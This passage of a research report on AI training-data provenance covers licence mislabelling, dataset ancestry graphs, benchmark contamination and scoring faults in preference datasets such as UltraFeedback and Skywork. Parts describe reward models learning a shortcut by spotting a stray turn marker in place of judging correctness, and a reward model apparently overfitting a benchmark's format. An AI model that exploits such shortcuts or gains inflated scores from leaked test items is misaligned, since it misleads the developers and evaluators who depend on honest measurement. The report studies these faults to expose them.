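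Hugging Face showed a licence for 569 of the datasets, and the auditors put 309 of those (54%) in a different category. In 164 cases the site showed a licence that allowed commercial use, but the auditors found none that covered the data. They suspected that contributors had often mistaken a licence on code for a licence on data. Some of those labels may still reflect what the creator wanted, since a creator who put one MIT file in a repository may have meant it to cover everything there. The 122 restricted datasets that were labelled as open to commercial use are more worrying. They made up about a quarter of all the datasets with that label on Hugging Face.

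Even that number depends on how data generated by OpenAI's models is classified. Mahari and colleagues counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, though they acknowledged that it is disputed whether the terms apply to people who never agreed to them. The terms made up 12.3% of the licences they recorded. Under their rule, a dataset of ChatGPT answers with an MIT label counts as mislabelled.

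Auditors also disagree about what a missing licence means. Mahari and colleagues argued that a creator who attached no licence had imposed no conditions, so developers could often treat the dataset as open to commercial use. In *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), Jewitt, Li and colleagues argued instead that without a licence, the creator keeps every right. The second reading is closer to how copyright works by default, and a cautious company would follow it.

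### What later audits added

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports the initiative's next audit, which was also done by hand. It covered 3,717 text datasets in 108 collections, twice as many datasets as the 2023 audit, and recorded each dataset's own licence and the terms attached to its sources. About 21% of the text, measured in tokens, was in datasets with a restrictive licence, but 99.8% was in datasets where at least one source had a non-commercial restriction, frequently because a commercial model had written some of the material.

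That second percentage is less alarming than it sounds, because a single restricted source puts a whole dataset in the restricted group, and counting by tokens gives a few enormous datasets most of the weight. Longpre and colleagues left developers to decide, based on their local law, whether they must obey every source's terms.

More recent audits use software to examine far more datasets. According to a figure cited by Jewitt and colleagues, 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag. That figure covers the whole site, while the 2023 audit covered popular collections, so the two figures can't show whether labelling has improved. They suggest that missing licences are still normal.

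### How republishing strips licence terms

Suppose a university releases 10,000 questions and answers under a share-alike licence. A curator merges them with four other datasets, uploads the result and enters "MIT" in the licence field. The curator has no right to drop the share-alike condition, but the upload process doesn't prevent it. The next developer sees an MIT licence and would have to trace all five sources to discover that it is wrong.

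If two of the source datasets have different share-alike licences, the curator can't satisfy both, because each requires the merged dataset to use its own licence. Mahari and colleagues found that repackagers frequently replace share-alike terms with stricter or looser ones.

In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) audited datasets with an AI agent built at LG AI Research. The agent reads a dataset's web pages, lists its sources and licence terms, then repeats the process for each source until none remain. Starting from 3,612 datasets, it identified 17,429 datasets, websites, models and tools, but found licence terms for only 8,072 of them.

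The agent scores each item from 1 to 5 on 14 legal criteria, such as whether users may modify the data. It then calculates a second result for the whole dataset from the lowest score on each criterion anywhere in its ancestry. UltraFeedback, the preference dataset that GPT-4 judged, has an MIT label and on its own falls in the third safest of seven classes. It drops to the riskiest class once the agent includes GPT-4 and the web text underlying UltraFeedback's sources.

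Of 2,852 datasets whose own terms appeared to allow commercial use, only 605 (21%) still did after this step. The method is deliberately strict, so one small, poorly documented source can disqualify a large dataset. The 21% is best read as the share that a very cautious legal department might approve, and the other 79% are not necessarily illegal to use.

The agent also examined 25,266 links between an item and one of its direct sources. In 8,268 of them the source's terms appeared to prohibit redistribution altogether, and in another 1,637 the new version failed to meet a condition such as share-alike. These two groups make up 39% of the links.

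Human checking might not have been more accurate. On a test set of 216 datasets, the agent's lists of sources had an 81% overlap with the lists that five legal experts agreed on after discussion, compared with 64% for lawyers working alone. The agent cost 29 cents per dataset and the lawyers cost $207. The agent's developers ran this test themselves, but it suggests that careful manual audits also miss sources.

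### From datasets to models and applications

Licence terms become even scarcer once someone trains a model on a dataset. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues followed 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset to a model whose publisher listed it as training data, and that model to a GitHub application that runs it. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while each type of licence with stronger obligations survived less than 7% of the time. Share-alike terms, for example, survived in 739 of 15,678 chains.

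Most of the loss of licence terms occurred between dataset and model. Jewitt and colleagues think developers know how to release permissive software, and fall back on a permissive label when they meet a condition they can't satisfy. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported the same pattern in an earlier count, with 3.9% of share-alike terms and 20.7% of non-commercial terms carrying over from dataset to model.

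These figures don't measure how often people break the law. Share-alike clauses apply to adaptations of a work, and Mahari and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether a trained model is an adaptation of its training data. If it isn't, a developer may train on share-alike records and release the model under Apache 2.0 without breaching the records' licences. There is a much stronger case against a curator who republishes the records under looser terms, because the new dataset contains copies of them.

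The chains are also an uneven sample. Developers declare the training data for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, and a dataset behind one popular model can appear in thousands of chains. Many of the most influential datasets in the audit, such as ImageNet, contain images or general text rather than instructions.

Even a dataset with a correct permissive label may lack the documents its licence requires. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) searched for these documents in 1,015 datasets labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. They found that 96.5% lacked the licence text and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. The licence text sets out the permission and its conditions, so a tag alone leaves it unclear what the creator granted and who should be credited. Of the models trained on datasets that included everything, 27.59% kept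 the notice. A curator could add the missing files in minutes, but someone who has copied another person's records may not know whose name to put in them.

### Data written by commercial models

The restriction on records generated by a commercial model comes from a contract, which generally binds only the people who agreed to it. OpenAI's rule against using its output to develop competing models, for example, is part of the terms its customers accept. Copyright differs in that anyone who copies a work needs the copyright holder's permission, even if the two have never dealt with each other.

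Suppose Ana pays for access to an OpenAI model, generates 5,000 answers and publishes them under an MIT licence. Ben downloads them and trains a chatbot. Ana may have broken her agreement with OpenAI, but Mahari and colleagues consider this uncertain because publishing a dataset is not the same as building a competitor. Ben has never had an OpenAI account, so he has not agreed to its terms. OpenAI could still try to pursue him under copyright law, if it owns copyright in the answers, or under unfair competition law, but Mahari and colleagues think a case against someone in his position would be harder to win.

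Ben can't answer any of this from the MIT label, because Ana can license only the rights she has. He also needs to know which model wrote the answers and what its terms were on that date, and a dataset card may include neither.

AI companies often defend training on scraped text as fair use, an American doctrine that sometimes lets people copy protected work without permission, particularly for a new purpose. Mahari and colleagues expect this defence to be weaker for instruction datasets, because their creators made them to train models. Jewitt and colleagues describe the best-known settlement in this area, which Anthropic reached for $1.5 billion after a court found that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. That case depended on how the company had obtained the books, which is the kind of history these audits try to recover.

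### Mapping the ancestry of datasets

A new dataset can also inherit its sources' duplicates, errors and test questions. *Tracing the Roots*, published in April 2026 mostly by researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, maps the ancestry of datasets to track these problems. The researchers started with 83 widely used datasets for mathematics, code, science and general conversation and traced their sources, which produced a map of 430 datasets joined by 971 links.

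The map is a directed graph, G = (V, E), where V is the set of datasets and E is the set of links between them. A link from A to B means B's makers used A to build B. A is then an upstream source of B, and B is downstream of A. If C was built from B, A is also an upstream source of C, two links away. The full set of paths leading to a dataset is its lineage.

The makers of dataset B may have copied dataset A's records, combined them with other records, used them as seeds, rewritten A's questions, or kept the questions and had a stronger model write new answers. The graph stores the type of use with each link because a wrong answer in A will reach B if B's makers copied the records, but probably not if they kept only the questions.

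For each dataset, GPT-5.1 searched the dataset card for papers, code repositories and blog posts, and a faster Gemini model retrieved and summarized them. Several copies of GPT-5.1 then listed the dataset's sources, with a confidence level and supporting evidence for each. A third model merged the lists and matched informal names to entries on Hugging Face. The software removed any link whose source was newer than the dataset, and people reviewed the low-confidence links. The process then repeated for each source, stopping at datasets with no named sources or from before 2020.

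Mathematics datasets had the longest ancestries because their makers keep refining the same problems. Nineteen datasets in the graph draw directly on MATH, a 2021 collection of competition problems, and 14 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. General conversation datasets tend to combine many sources and have shorter histories. Ai2's Tülu 3 mixture has both many direct sources (18) and a long ancestry (up to eight links). A fault in the earliest dataset on its longest path would have passed through seven others before reaching Tülu 3.

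### Repeated records in open-instruct-v1

Sources that look independent may share an ancestor. The researchers measured the effect with a redundancy rate, the percentage of a dataset's records that are exact repeats, with the same instruction, any additional input and output. Of the 83 starting datasets, 17 had a rate above 1%.

The highest figure was 46.48%, for open-instruct-v1, a collection that one Hugging Face user published in 2023. *Tracing the Roots* attributes this to material from Self-Instruct, an earlier dataset of model-written tasks, entering the collection twice. The curator included Self-Instruct directly and also included Alpaca, which the graph shows as a descendant of Self-Instruct.

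The count of repeats is solid, but this explanation for it is less certain. Alpaca's makers used Self-Instruct's method and starting examples to generate new records, which should rarely match the old ones word for word. Some of the repetition may have a different cause, such as another source that the graph doesn't show. Checking this would require tracing each duplicate record to its origin.

Fast-Math-R1-SFT is a clearer case. Its makers combined OpenR1-Math-220k with Light-R1-SFTData, which already contained material from OpenR1-Math-220k, and 5.30% of the records were repeats.

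Duplicates make a dataset look larger than it is and give the repeated records, including any that are wrong, extra weight in training. A curator can remove exact copies with a short script, without knowing their ancestry. The ancestry graph is more useful earlier, when a curator is choosing sources and could avoid paying to process the same material twice.

### Test questions in Caco-1.3M

Curators can also inherit benchmark contamination without using the benchmark themselves. *Tracing the Roots* measures the contamination rate as the percentage of a benchmark's questions that appear word for word in a training dataset, whether or not the answers match.

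Caco-1.3M, a dataset of about 1.3 million math records, contains 1,672 of the 4,406 questions that the researchers checked from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems. That is a contamination rate of 37.95%. Caco's makers did not include Omni-MATH as a source, but they used two datasets that had:

| Dataset | Omni-MATH questions found | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset (upstream) | 3,502 | 79.48% |
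| Big-Math-RL-Verified (upstream) | 2,554 | 57.97% |
| Caco-1.3M | 1,672 | 37.95% |

The two upstream datasets must share at least 1,650 of these questions, because their counts add up to 6,056 and there are only 4,406 questions in total. Many of the questions could therefore have reached Caco through either dataset, so removing only one might not have helped much.

The rate is the share of benchmark questions that appear in Caco, not the share of Caco's records that are test questions. If each question appears once, the test questions make up only about 0.13% of Caco's records, so a reviewer reading a random sample of 500 would most likely see none of them. But a developer who trains a model on Caco and then reports its Omni-MATH score may be testing it on questions from its training data.

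Exact matching misses reworded questions, so the true overlap may be higher. The route these problems took into Caco is also inferred. Olympiad problems circulate widely, and some could have come from another collection. The documented links and the large overlap make the two upstream datasets the most likely source, but the count alone can't rule out others.

The researchers found contamination in 19 datasets across five benchmarks, including UltraFeedback, which contains nearly all of the TruthfulQA test. The number of benchmark questions tends to fall as one dataset draws on another, and sometimes appears to reach zero. Of 799 questions in TheoremQA, a test of university-level theorems, 564 were in Open-Platypus, 498 in OpenHermes-2.5, which draws on it, and 371 in AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which draws on OpenHermes. LIMO, a very small math dataset, also descends from DeepScaleR, yet the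 published counts list no Omni-MATH questions for it. Curators can therefore use links between datasets to decide where to look for contamination, but they can confirm it only by searching the records.

### Missing and mistaken links

The graph can include only what dataset makers have disclosed, so the language models cannot find a source that the makers forgot or hid. Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT has no upstream source in the graph, yet 19.89% of its records are exact repeats. The repeats may come from an undocumented source or from a mistake in preparing the file. Of the 430 datasets, 212 have no recorded source. Some of those are original work, and others may just have short dataset cards.

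Language models can also misread existing documentation. When a card described a dataset only as "based on" another, the software inferred the relationship from context or recorded it as direct inclusion, which may overstate how much the makers copied. The graph also contains wrong dates. It lists FineWeb, a web corpus that Hugging Face published in 2024, as released in September 2021. Since the software uses dates to reject impossible links, an error like this could remove a real link or let a false one through. *Tracing the Roots* doesn't report how many links in a random sample a human reviewer would accept, so the overall error rate is unknown.

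Measures of depth depend on how researchers count. *OpenDataArena*, from the same laboratory, included an earlier version of the graph in December 2025, with 411 datasets and 941 links. The average depth for mathematics was 5.18 in that version and 2.92 in the one published four months later, while the average for general conversation fell from 4.83 to 1.05. The two versions used different starting datasets and grouped subjects differently. The earlier one also reported 435 upstream sources for AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, more than the whole graph contains, so it presumably counted some sources once for each path. In both versions, a few old mathematics datasets are the ancestors of a great many newer ones, and this finding is more reliable than any particular average.

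The researchers tried using the graph to build a better dataset. They took 31 datasets with no recorded sources, removed duplicates and ended up with 570,000 instructions. These scored 452 on a measure of variety, slightly above OpenHermes-2.5 (438) and well above several larger collections. They did not report training a model on this dataset, so it isn't known whether the extra variety is useful.

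### Measuring what a dataset is worth

A dataset can have a clean licence and a clear ancestry and still be poor training data. *OpenDataArena* measured the training value of datasets directly by fine-tuning the same base models on one dataset at a time, with fixed training settings, and testing each resulting model on 22 benchmarks. It covered more than 120 datasets in over 600 training runs, which few curators could afford. Because only the dataset changed, differences in scores should come from the data.

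A dataset's value depended on the model. The team ranked the leading datasets by how well they worked for Qwen2.5 and for its successor, Qwen3, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

| Subject | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.902 |
| Science | 0.354 |
| Code | 0.281 |
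| General conversation | −0.323 |

Mathematics datasets that were good for the older model were nearly always good for the newer one, Qwen3. For general conversation datasets, the ranking partly reversed. The team suggests that Qwen3 had already learned what these datasets teach, so training on them added little or even made the model worse. A quality rating on a dataset card could therefore go out of date even if the data doesn't change.

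The team also looked for features that predict a dataset's value. Longer answers correlated with better results in mathematics (0.81) and slightly worse results in code (−0.29), so a filter that helps with one subject may hurt another. These correlations are across whole datasets, and datasets with long answers may also be newer or come from stronger models, so they don't prove that making answers longer would help.

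Contamination makes the rankings harder to interpret. On Qwen2.5, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled came first in mathematics, raising the average score by 37.7 points, and third in code. The benchmarks included Omni-MATH and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. *Tracing the Roots* later found that the dataset contains 28.94% of the Omni-MATH questions and 45 of the 101 LiveCodeBench questions checked. The mathematics average covers nine benchmarks, so leaked questions from one of them are unlikely to explain a gain of that size. They could still affect the order of datasets with similar scores, and *OpenDataArena* warns that leakage undermines leaderboards.

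These results are all for instruction datasets used alone, whereas developers usually train on mixtures. A dataset that ranks poorly alone might still supply something a mixture lacks. The team had not yet tested preference datasets but planned to add them.

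## Errors found after release and where they spread

Audits like these count faults across many datasets but rarely track what happens after someone finds one. For a few popular preference datasets, bug reports, discussion threads and papers contain enough detail to trace a fault from its discovery to the copies and models where it remained.

### How UltraFeedback was made

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference dataset in which GPT-4, rather than human raters, judged the answers. The 63,967 prompts came from six public datasets. Four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models, so the answers to a prompt usually varied in quality.

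GPT-4 then scored the four answers to each prompt together, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate request for each answer, it wrote a critique suggesting improvements and gave an overall score out of 10.

Users could train on the average of the four scores or on the overall score. The two should broadly agree, since the same model was judging the same answer. DPO needs pairs, so a developer also has to pick one preferred and one rejected answer from each group of four. The H4 team at Hugging Face trained Zephyr, an early open chat model, on pairs labeled with the overall scores.

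### Bad answers with a score of 10

In November 2023, staff at Argilla, which makes software for reviewing datasets, were using UltraFeedback to train their own model. They sorted the preferred answers by score, highest first, and found that some of the top-rated answers were poor. When they compared GPT-4's critiques with the scores, they found highly negative critiques of answers scored 10. Argilla quickly identified hundreds of these cases and then narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

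In a GitHub issue, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), the company linked the bug to answers with the lowest score. A script that turned a 1 into a 10 could explain this.

If GPT-4 gave four answers overall scores of 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the file recorded the 1 as a 10, the worst answer would become the preferred one. This does more damage than a small scoring error, which might not change the order of the answers.

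If each of the 2,000 examples belonged to a different prompt, the fault affected about 3% of prompts. Someone reading 50 random records would expect to find one or two faulty ones, and might not recognise them without the critique. Sorting by score exposed the fault because it put all the suspicious records at the top of the list. A developer who kept only the highest-rated answers to improve the data would have ended up with a larger share of bad ones.

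Argilla reported the bug to UltraFeedback's makers and told the H4 team, whose Zephyr data contained the same faulty scores. It was still working to fix the original dataset when it published its account. For its own model, Notus, it ignored the overall scores and chose preferred answers by averaging the four separate scores.

It is hard to tell how much the old pairs harmed Zephyr. A fair test would train the same model twice, once with the faulty scores and once without. In a related comparison by Cui and colleagues, a reward model trained with the separate scores agreed with human judges 71.0% of the time on average, against 69.9% for one trained with overall scores. They suggested that separate scores are more precise and that GPT-4 is more consistent when it sees all the answers together. The scoring bug may also have contributed to the difference, if their experiment used the faulty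 overall scores.

### Test questions in the same dataset

Cui and colleagues deliberately included in UltraFeedback all the questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They wanted prompts about truthfulness, and TruthfulQA's reference answers made the judging easier. Besides containing the questions, UltraFeedback may therefore have revealed something about the correct answers through its labels.

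The paper discloses that TruthfulQA was among the sources. Cui and colleagues also searched for overlap with three other test sets, removed 48 matching records, and advised researchers to check the dataset against their own benchmarks before using it. But a developer who downloaded a ready-made set of pairs from another account might never have read that advice.

While Ai2 was building a model on UltraFeedback, Lambert noticed that the dataset contained TruthfulQA prompts. Posting as natolambert in the thread *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, he told the organisers of Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models that Zephyr and the Ai2 model had both been trained on those prompts, which probably inflated their scores. One organiser thanked him and asked for a list of models to flag, ideally with a source for each. No list followed, and the organisers closed the thread for inactivity.

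The request for a complete list was reasonable but very hard to fulfil. The list would have to include every model trained on UltraFeedback or on anything derived from it, and most publishers on Hugging Face don't declare their training data.

Ai2 and Argilla each published a copy without the TruthfulQA prompts. Argilla's collection page, *preference datasets for dpo*, lists its corrected copy alongside the earlier one. The table compares both copies without the prompts with the pairs used to train Zephyr.

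| Version | Basis for the preferred answer | TruthfulQA prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs used for Zephyr | Overall score, including the faulty 10s | Present |
| Argilla's first version | Average of the four separate scores | Present |
| Argilla's cleaned version | Average of the four separate scores | Removed |

Someone who switched to Argilla's first version to avoid the faulty scores still got the test questions. Users can't tell from the word "cleaned" in a dataset's name which faults the curator removed, so they have to find and read the notes for each version.

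People who used the finished models had even less information. In the thread *TruthfulQA contamination*, the user YodelJudo asked a model's developers whether it had inherited the problem from Zephyr's pairs or whether they had filtered those prompts out. YodelJudo had already traced the model to its training data, named both cleaned datasets, and also asked about a second version of the model. Only the developers could say what they had filtered, and the thread shows no reply.

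UltraFeedback is still popular. *Helpful or Safe?* calls it widely used and examines a different issue, how its labels trade off helpfulness against safety.

### Skywork's overlap with a leaderboard

Skywork AI, a Chinese developer, built its preference dataset entirely from public sources, keeping 81,973 of about 378,000 pairs from seven datasets (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*). It used these pairs to train a reward model that took first place on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers.

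About a third of the pairs (27,785) came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset that Argilla had published. The Magpie method gives a chat model the opening of a conversation template without a question. The model generates a plausible user question and then answers it. For Magpie Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B generated both the questions and the answers. A reward model called ArmoRM scored five answers to each question, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair.

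Lambert, who helped create RewardBench, found that some of these questions matched the benchmark's own. He wrote in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, under the same username, natolambert, "I would never expect a Magpie dataset to be contaminated." His best guess was that Meta had trained Llama on some of the prompts and the model then reproduced them. If so, test questions can pass from one dataset to another through a model, without anyone copying a file.

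He searched for shared runs of seven or more words, published the script and the matching prompts, and released a cleaned copy of the dataset. RewardBench's leaderboard also began flagging models known to have trained on the data. This response went much further than the one to his TruthfulQA report, probably because this case involved a leaderboard he helped to run.

Liu and colleagues used the script to find the contaminated prompts from Magpie Ultra, removed them and released the result as version 0.2. When they retrained their models, the scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger, although they should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. Liu and colleagues suspected that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. The problem was not specific to Skywork, since the same script found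 15,349 contaminated prompts in Preference 700K, a collection that many other reward models had used.

### The marker in the rejected answers

A different group found another fault in version 0.2. While preparing data to train reward models that reason before they judge, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, noticed that every rejected answer from Magpie Ultra contained a formatting token that opens a new turn in a conversation, while none of the preferred answers did. The rejected answers also tended to continue into several turns, as if the model had finished its reply and then written the user's next message.

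*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the probability of getting fewer heads than tails in ten coin flips. The rejected answer estimates 25%, although the correct figure is about 38%, and then runs on into a made-up exchange with the user. The preferred answer is neatly laid out in steps, but its list of possible outcomes omits the case of no heads. A reward model that learned to check the mathematics could find errors in both answers, while one that learned to look for the marker would pick the preferred answer without doing any mathematics.

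The usual training method rewards exactly that. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−d)), where d = r(preferred) − r(rejected)

If the reward model scores the two answers equally, d is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If it learns to subtract 4 points from any answer that contains the marker, d rises to 4 and the loss falls to 0.02. The same penalty lowers the loss on every pair in the Magpie Ultra subset.

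Once the reward model has learned to spot the stray marker, it learns little more from these pairs about correct mathematics or working code, the main subjects of the subset. The correction from each pair is proportional to 1 − 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. This factor is 0.5 when d is 0 and 0.018 when d is 4. Spotting the marker does not help the model later, when it compares two answers without stray markers.

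The labels may be reasonable, because an answer that runs on into an imaginary conversation is a bad answer. A reviewer who checked whether the better answer was marked as preferred might therefore approve pair after pair. The fault is in the pattern across pairs, which a reviewer can see only by comparing many of them or searching for the marker.

Chen and colleagues reported using version 0.2 of the data. Users of version 0.1 almost certainly received the marker too, because Liu and colleagues made version 0.2 by deleting pairs from version 0.1.

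| | Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 81,973 | 77,012 |
| Pairs from Magpie Ultra | 27,785 (34%) | about 22,800 (30%) |
| Prompts that overlap with RewardBench | 5,402 | 445 |
| Marker in Magpie Ultra's rejected answers | Almost certainly | Yes |

Correcting one fault thus left the other in place. The correction may also partly explain the puzzling rise in scores, since the deleted pairs came from the subset with the marker. Any effect was probably small, because more than 22,000 such pairs remained.

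Chen and colleagues dropped the whole subset from their training data and explained why in an appendix. More than a year later, Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained on version 0.2 with 22,624 Magpie Ultra pairs still included. They were studying a biased reward model, and they mention the markers in an appendix.

They estimated how a reward model's loss on test questions would change if a given training pair counted for more. One group of questions was hard mathematics in which the correct answer is shorter or more plainly formatted than the wrong one. Giving more weight to an average Skywork pair reduced the loss on this group, while doing the same for an average Magpie Ultra pair slightly increased it. This is a poor result for a subset that is mostly mathematics, and it fits the idea that the model learns a shortcut. But Magpie Ultra's preferred answers also tend to have headings and numbered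 steps, so the shortcut could be to reward tidy formatting rather than to penalize the marker.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION, the non-profit that supported OpenAssistant, came closer to a full recall with its LAION-5B dataset. The dataset, a list of more than five billion web links to images with their captions, was commonly used to train image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material, and LAION took the entire dataset offline. In August 2024 it published a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, after working with child protection organisations to identify and remove 2,236 links.

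Anyone looking for LAION-5B during those eight months would have found that its maker had withdrawn it, and later that it had a named successor. Argilla, by contrast, kept listing its uncorrected copy of UltraFeedback next to the corrected one. Keeping the old version available is defensible when a dataset contains some test questions, since researchers may need it to reproduce earlier results, but not when the dataset links to illegal images.

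LAION's recall did not reach existing copies of the dataset or models already trained on it, even though worldwide news coverage of the discovery helped LAION reach users. A wrong score in a preference dataset is unlikely to get that much coverage.

### Whether errors grow as they spread

The UltraFeedback and Skywork cases show that faults spread from one dataset to another, but not whether they become more common as they spread. The nearest measurement comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects they show, which researchers have long used to test image models. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images, originally labelled in 2012, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and 3.8% of the images showed none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

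Volkov and colleagues then checked six newer test sets that use those categories. Relabelling all six by hand would have taken too long, so they used two models that tend to make different mistakes. They counted a likely error when both models gave an image the same label and the test set's label was different. Both models can also give the same wrong label, so the researchers first measured how often this happened on ImageNet, using their corrected labels.

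The disagreement rate on the six test sets was 1.7 to 5.8 times the ImageNet rate, and Volkov and colleagues conclude that derived datasets "inherit and amplify" labelling errors. The ratios are good evidence that the newer test sets contain errors, at least 4,915 mislabelled images in total if the method's assumptions hold. They don't show that errors are more common there than in the original ImageNet, because the ImageNet rate relies on the corrected labels and so measures the models' shared mistakes, not the errors in the original dataset.

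The highest ratio, 5.8, is the least reliable. It comes from ImageNet-A, whose creators chose photographs that image models misclassify, so the two models are more likely to be wrong on the same photographs.

These test sets use newly collected images, so they inherited ImageNet's confusing or overlapping categories more than individual wrong labels. An instruction dataset could similarly inherit flaws in another project's scoring guidelines if its makers apply them to new answers. But the ratios are not a reliable guide to instruction data, which differs in content and purpose and often includes exact copies of older records.

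### Who found the faults and who heard about them

Outsiders found all the faults in UltraFeedback and Skywork described here, which was possible because the data was public. Details that a curator might easily have left out also mattered. Argilla recognised the faulty scores because Cui and colleagues had published GPT-4's critiques, and Chen and colleagues could remove the faulty Skywork pairs because each record named its source.

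Skywork trained its second generation of reward models on up to 40 million pairs but did not release the data, so outsiders could check it only indirectly. Zhilin Wang, who is something of a competitor as first author of the original HelpSteer paper, wondered whether the models' excellent scores came from contamination. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025) describes his test. Some questions in JudgeBench, another benchmark for reward models, include an instruction to repeat the final letter five times, which has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Wang removed that instruction and the repeated letters. The accuracy of Skywork's best model fell by 13.6 percentage points, while four similar Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9.

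The result suggests that the best model had overfitted to the benchmark's format. The test has only 154 questions, so the drop amounts to 21 answers, and Wang doesn't treat it as proof of contamination. If he had had access to the training data, he could have searched it for the test questions.

He also points out that RewardBench's warning flag puts developers who publish their training data at a disadvantage, because those who keep it private do not risk being flagged. A flag for undisclosed data would remove that disadvantage.

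Openness did much less to get news of the errors to the people who needed it. Argilla told two teams, Lambert told a leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues wrote an appendix. All did more than they had to, but none was responsible for finding every affected dataset and model, or able to. Cui and colleagues had left the search for test questions to users. The leaderboard's organisers asked the person who reported the problem to list the models. Nobody had the job of publishing an advisory, as software registries do when they learn of a dangerous package.

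Even without a complete list of users, a curator could have put a dated warning at the top of the dataset's page for new downloaders and published a list of the faulty record numbers so that people with old copies could repair them. Developers who had already trained a model would at least have known what to test for.

### How many faults remain

These histories can't show how common such faults are, because they include only faults that somebody found and wrote about. The datasets were popular, so more people looked at them. The faults were also relatively easy to confirm, since a harsh critique contradicts a score of 10 and a computer can search for a marker or a test question. A plausible but wrong answer with a good score would be much harder to notice.

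Wang, Donoway and Murfet print three pairs from Skywork in which a full answer was preferred to a refusal. In two of them, the preferred answer begins with what looks like a fragment of a label for the assistant's turn, a problem unrelated to Magpie Ultra. Three examples are too few to show whether this is common, but anyone with the dataset could count how often it occurs.

ImageNet shows how long it can take to find a dataset's errors. Earlier teams had found that between 11% and 22% of its validation images needed more than one label. Volkov and colleagues put the figure at 33%, partly because they looked for more objects in each image. They had expected to write the labelling rules once, but had to keep revising them as new problems appeared.

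Two independent reviews of the same dataset would allow a rough estimate of how many faulty records remain unfound. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 faulty records and another finds 50, with 20 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the records on the first reviewer's list, so the 50 are probably about half of a total of around 100. Together the reviewers found 70, which leaves about 30. The estimate would be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see, as the Magpie Ultra marker would be for reviewers who judge one pair at a time.

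## Whose preferences the labels record

A preference label that passes every check for errors can still reflect the values of whoever supplied it. Researchers have tested this by comparing published labels with other judges' verdicts and by looking for patterns in the labels, such as favoring flattering responses. Only a few datasets contain enough information to study who the annotators were.

### How four scores become one verdict

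GPT-4 gave each UltraFeedback answer four separate scores, none of them for safety. Many developers use ready-made preference pairs instead of those scores. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that in the pairs used to train Zephyr, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three. The rejected answer could therefore be terrible or almost as good as the preferred one.

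Suppose someone asks for a message that will frighten a former landlord into returning a deposit. Answer A is a message that threatens, without evidence, to report him for tax fraud. Answer B is a refusal to threaten him, followed by a firm letter with a deadline.

| | Answer A (threat) | Answer B (firm letter) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 5 | 2 |
| Helpfulness | 5 | 3 |
| Honesty | 4 | 5 |
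| Truthfulness | 4 | 5 |
| **Average of these four** | **4.5** | **3.75** |
| Safety | 1 | 5 |
| **Average of all five** | **3.8** | **4.0** |

Response A wins on UltraFeedback's four scores, but response B wins if safety is added with equal weight. The order changes once safety makes up about 16% of the total weight. Neither weighting is a mistake, but a pair can have only one winner, so somebody has to choose. Leaving safety out gives it a weight of zero, unless it influences the judge's other scores. A developer who returns to the raw file can reweight the four existing scores but would have to collect safety scores.

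*Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs and counted how often each scorer ranked the preferred answer first, to find out which choice the labels record.

| Scorer | Pairs in the same order | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, general quality | 365 | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, general quality | 373 | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B, safety score only | 226 | 45.2% |

The safety score comes from a part of ArmoRM trained on BeaverTails, a separate collection of safety judgments. The score agrees with the labels slightly less than half the time, and chance alone would produce a result that far from 50% only about 3% of the time. The study concludes that the labels reflect one trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than quality in general.

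The gap between the general scorers and the safety scorer is too large to be sampling error. The evidence that the labels favour unsafe answers is weaker. If most of the 500 prompts were harmless, the safety scorer was ranking many pairs on meaningless differences and would have agreed with the labels about half the time. The 45.2% agreement would be more worrying if it came only from prompts where a helpful answer could do harm.

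### Reward models as judges

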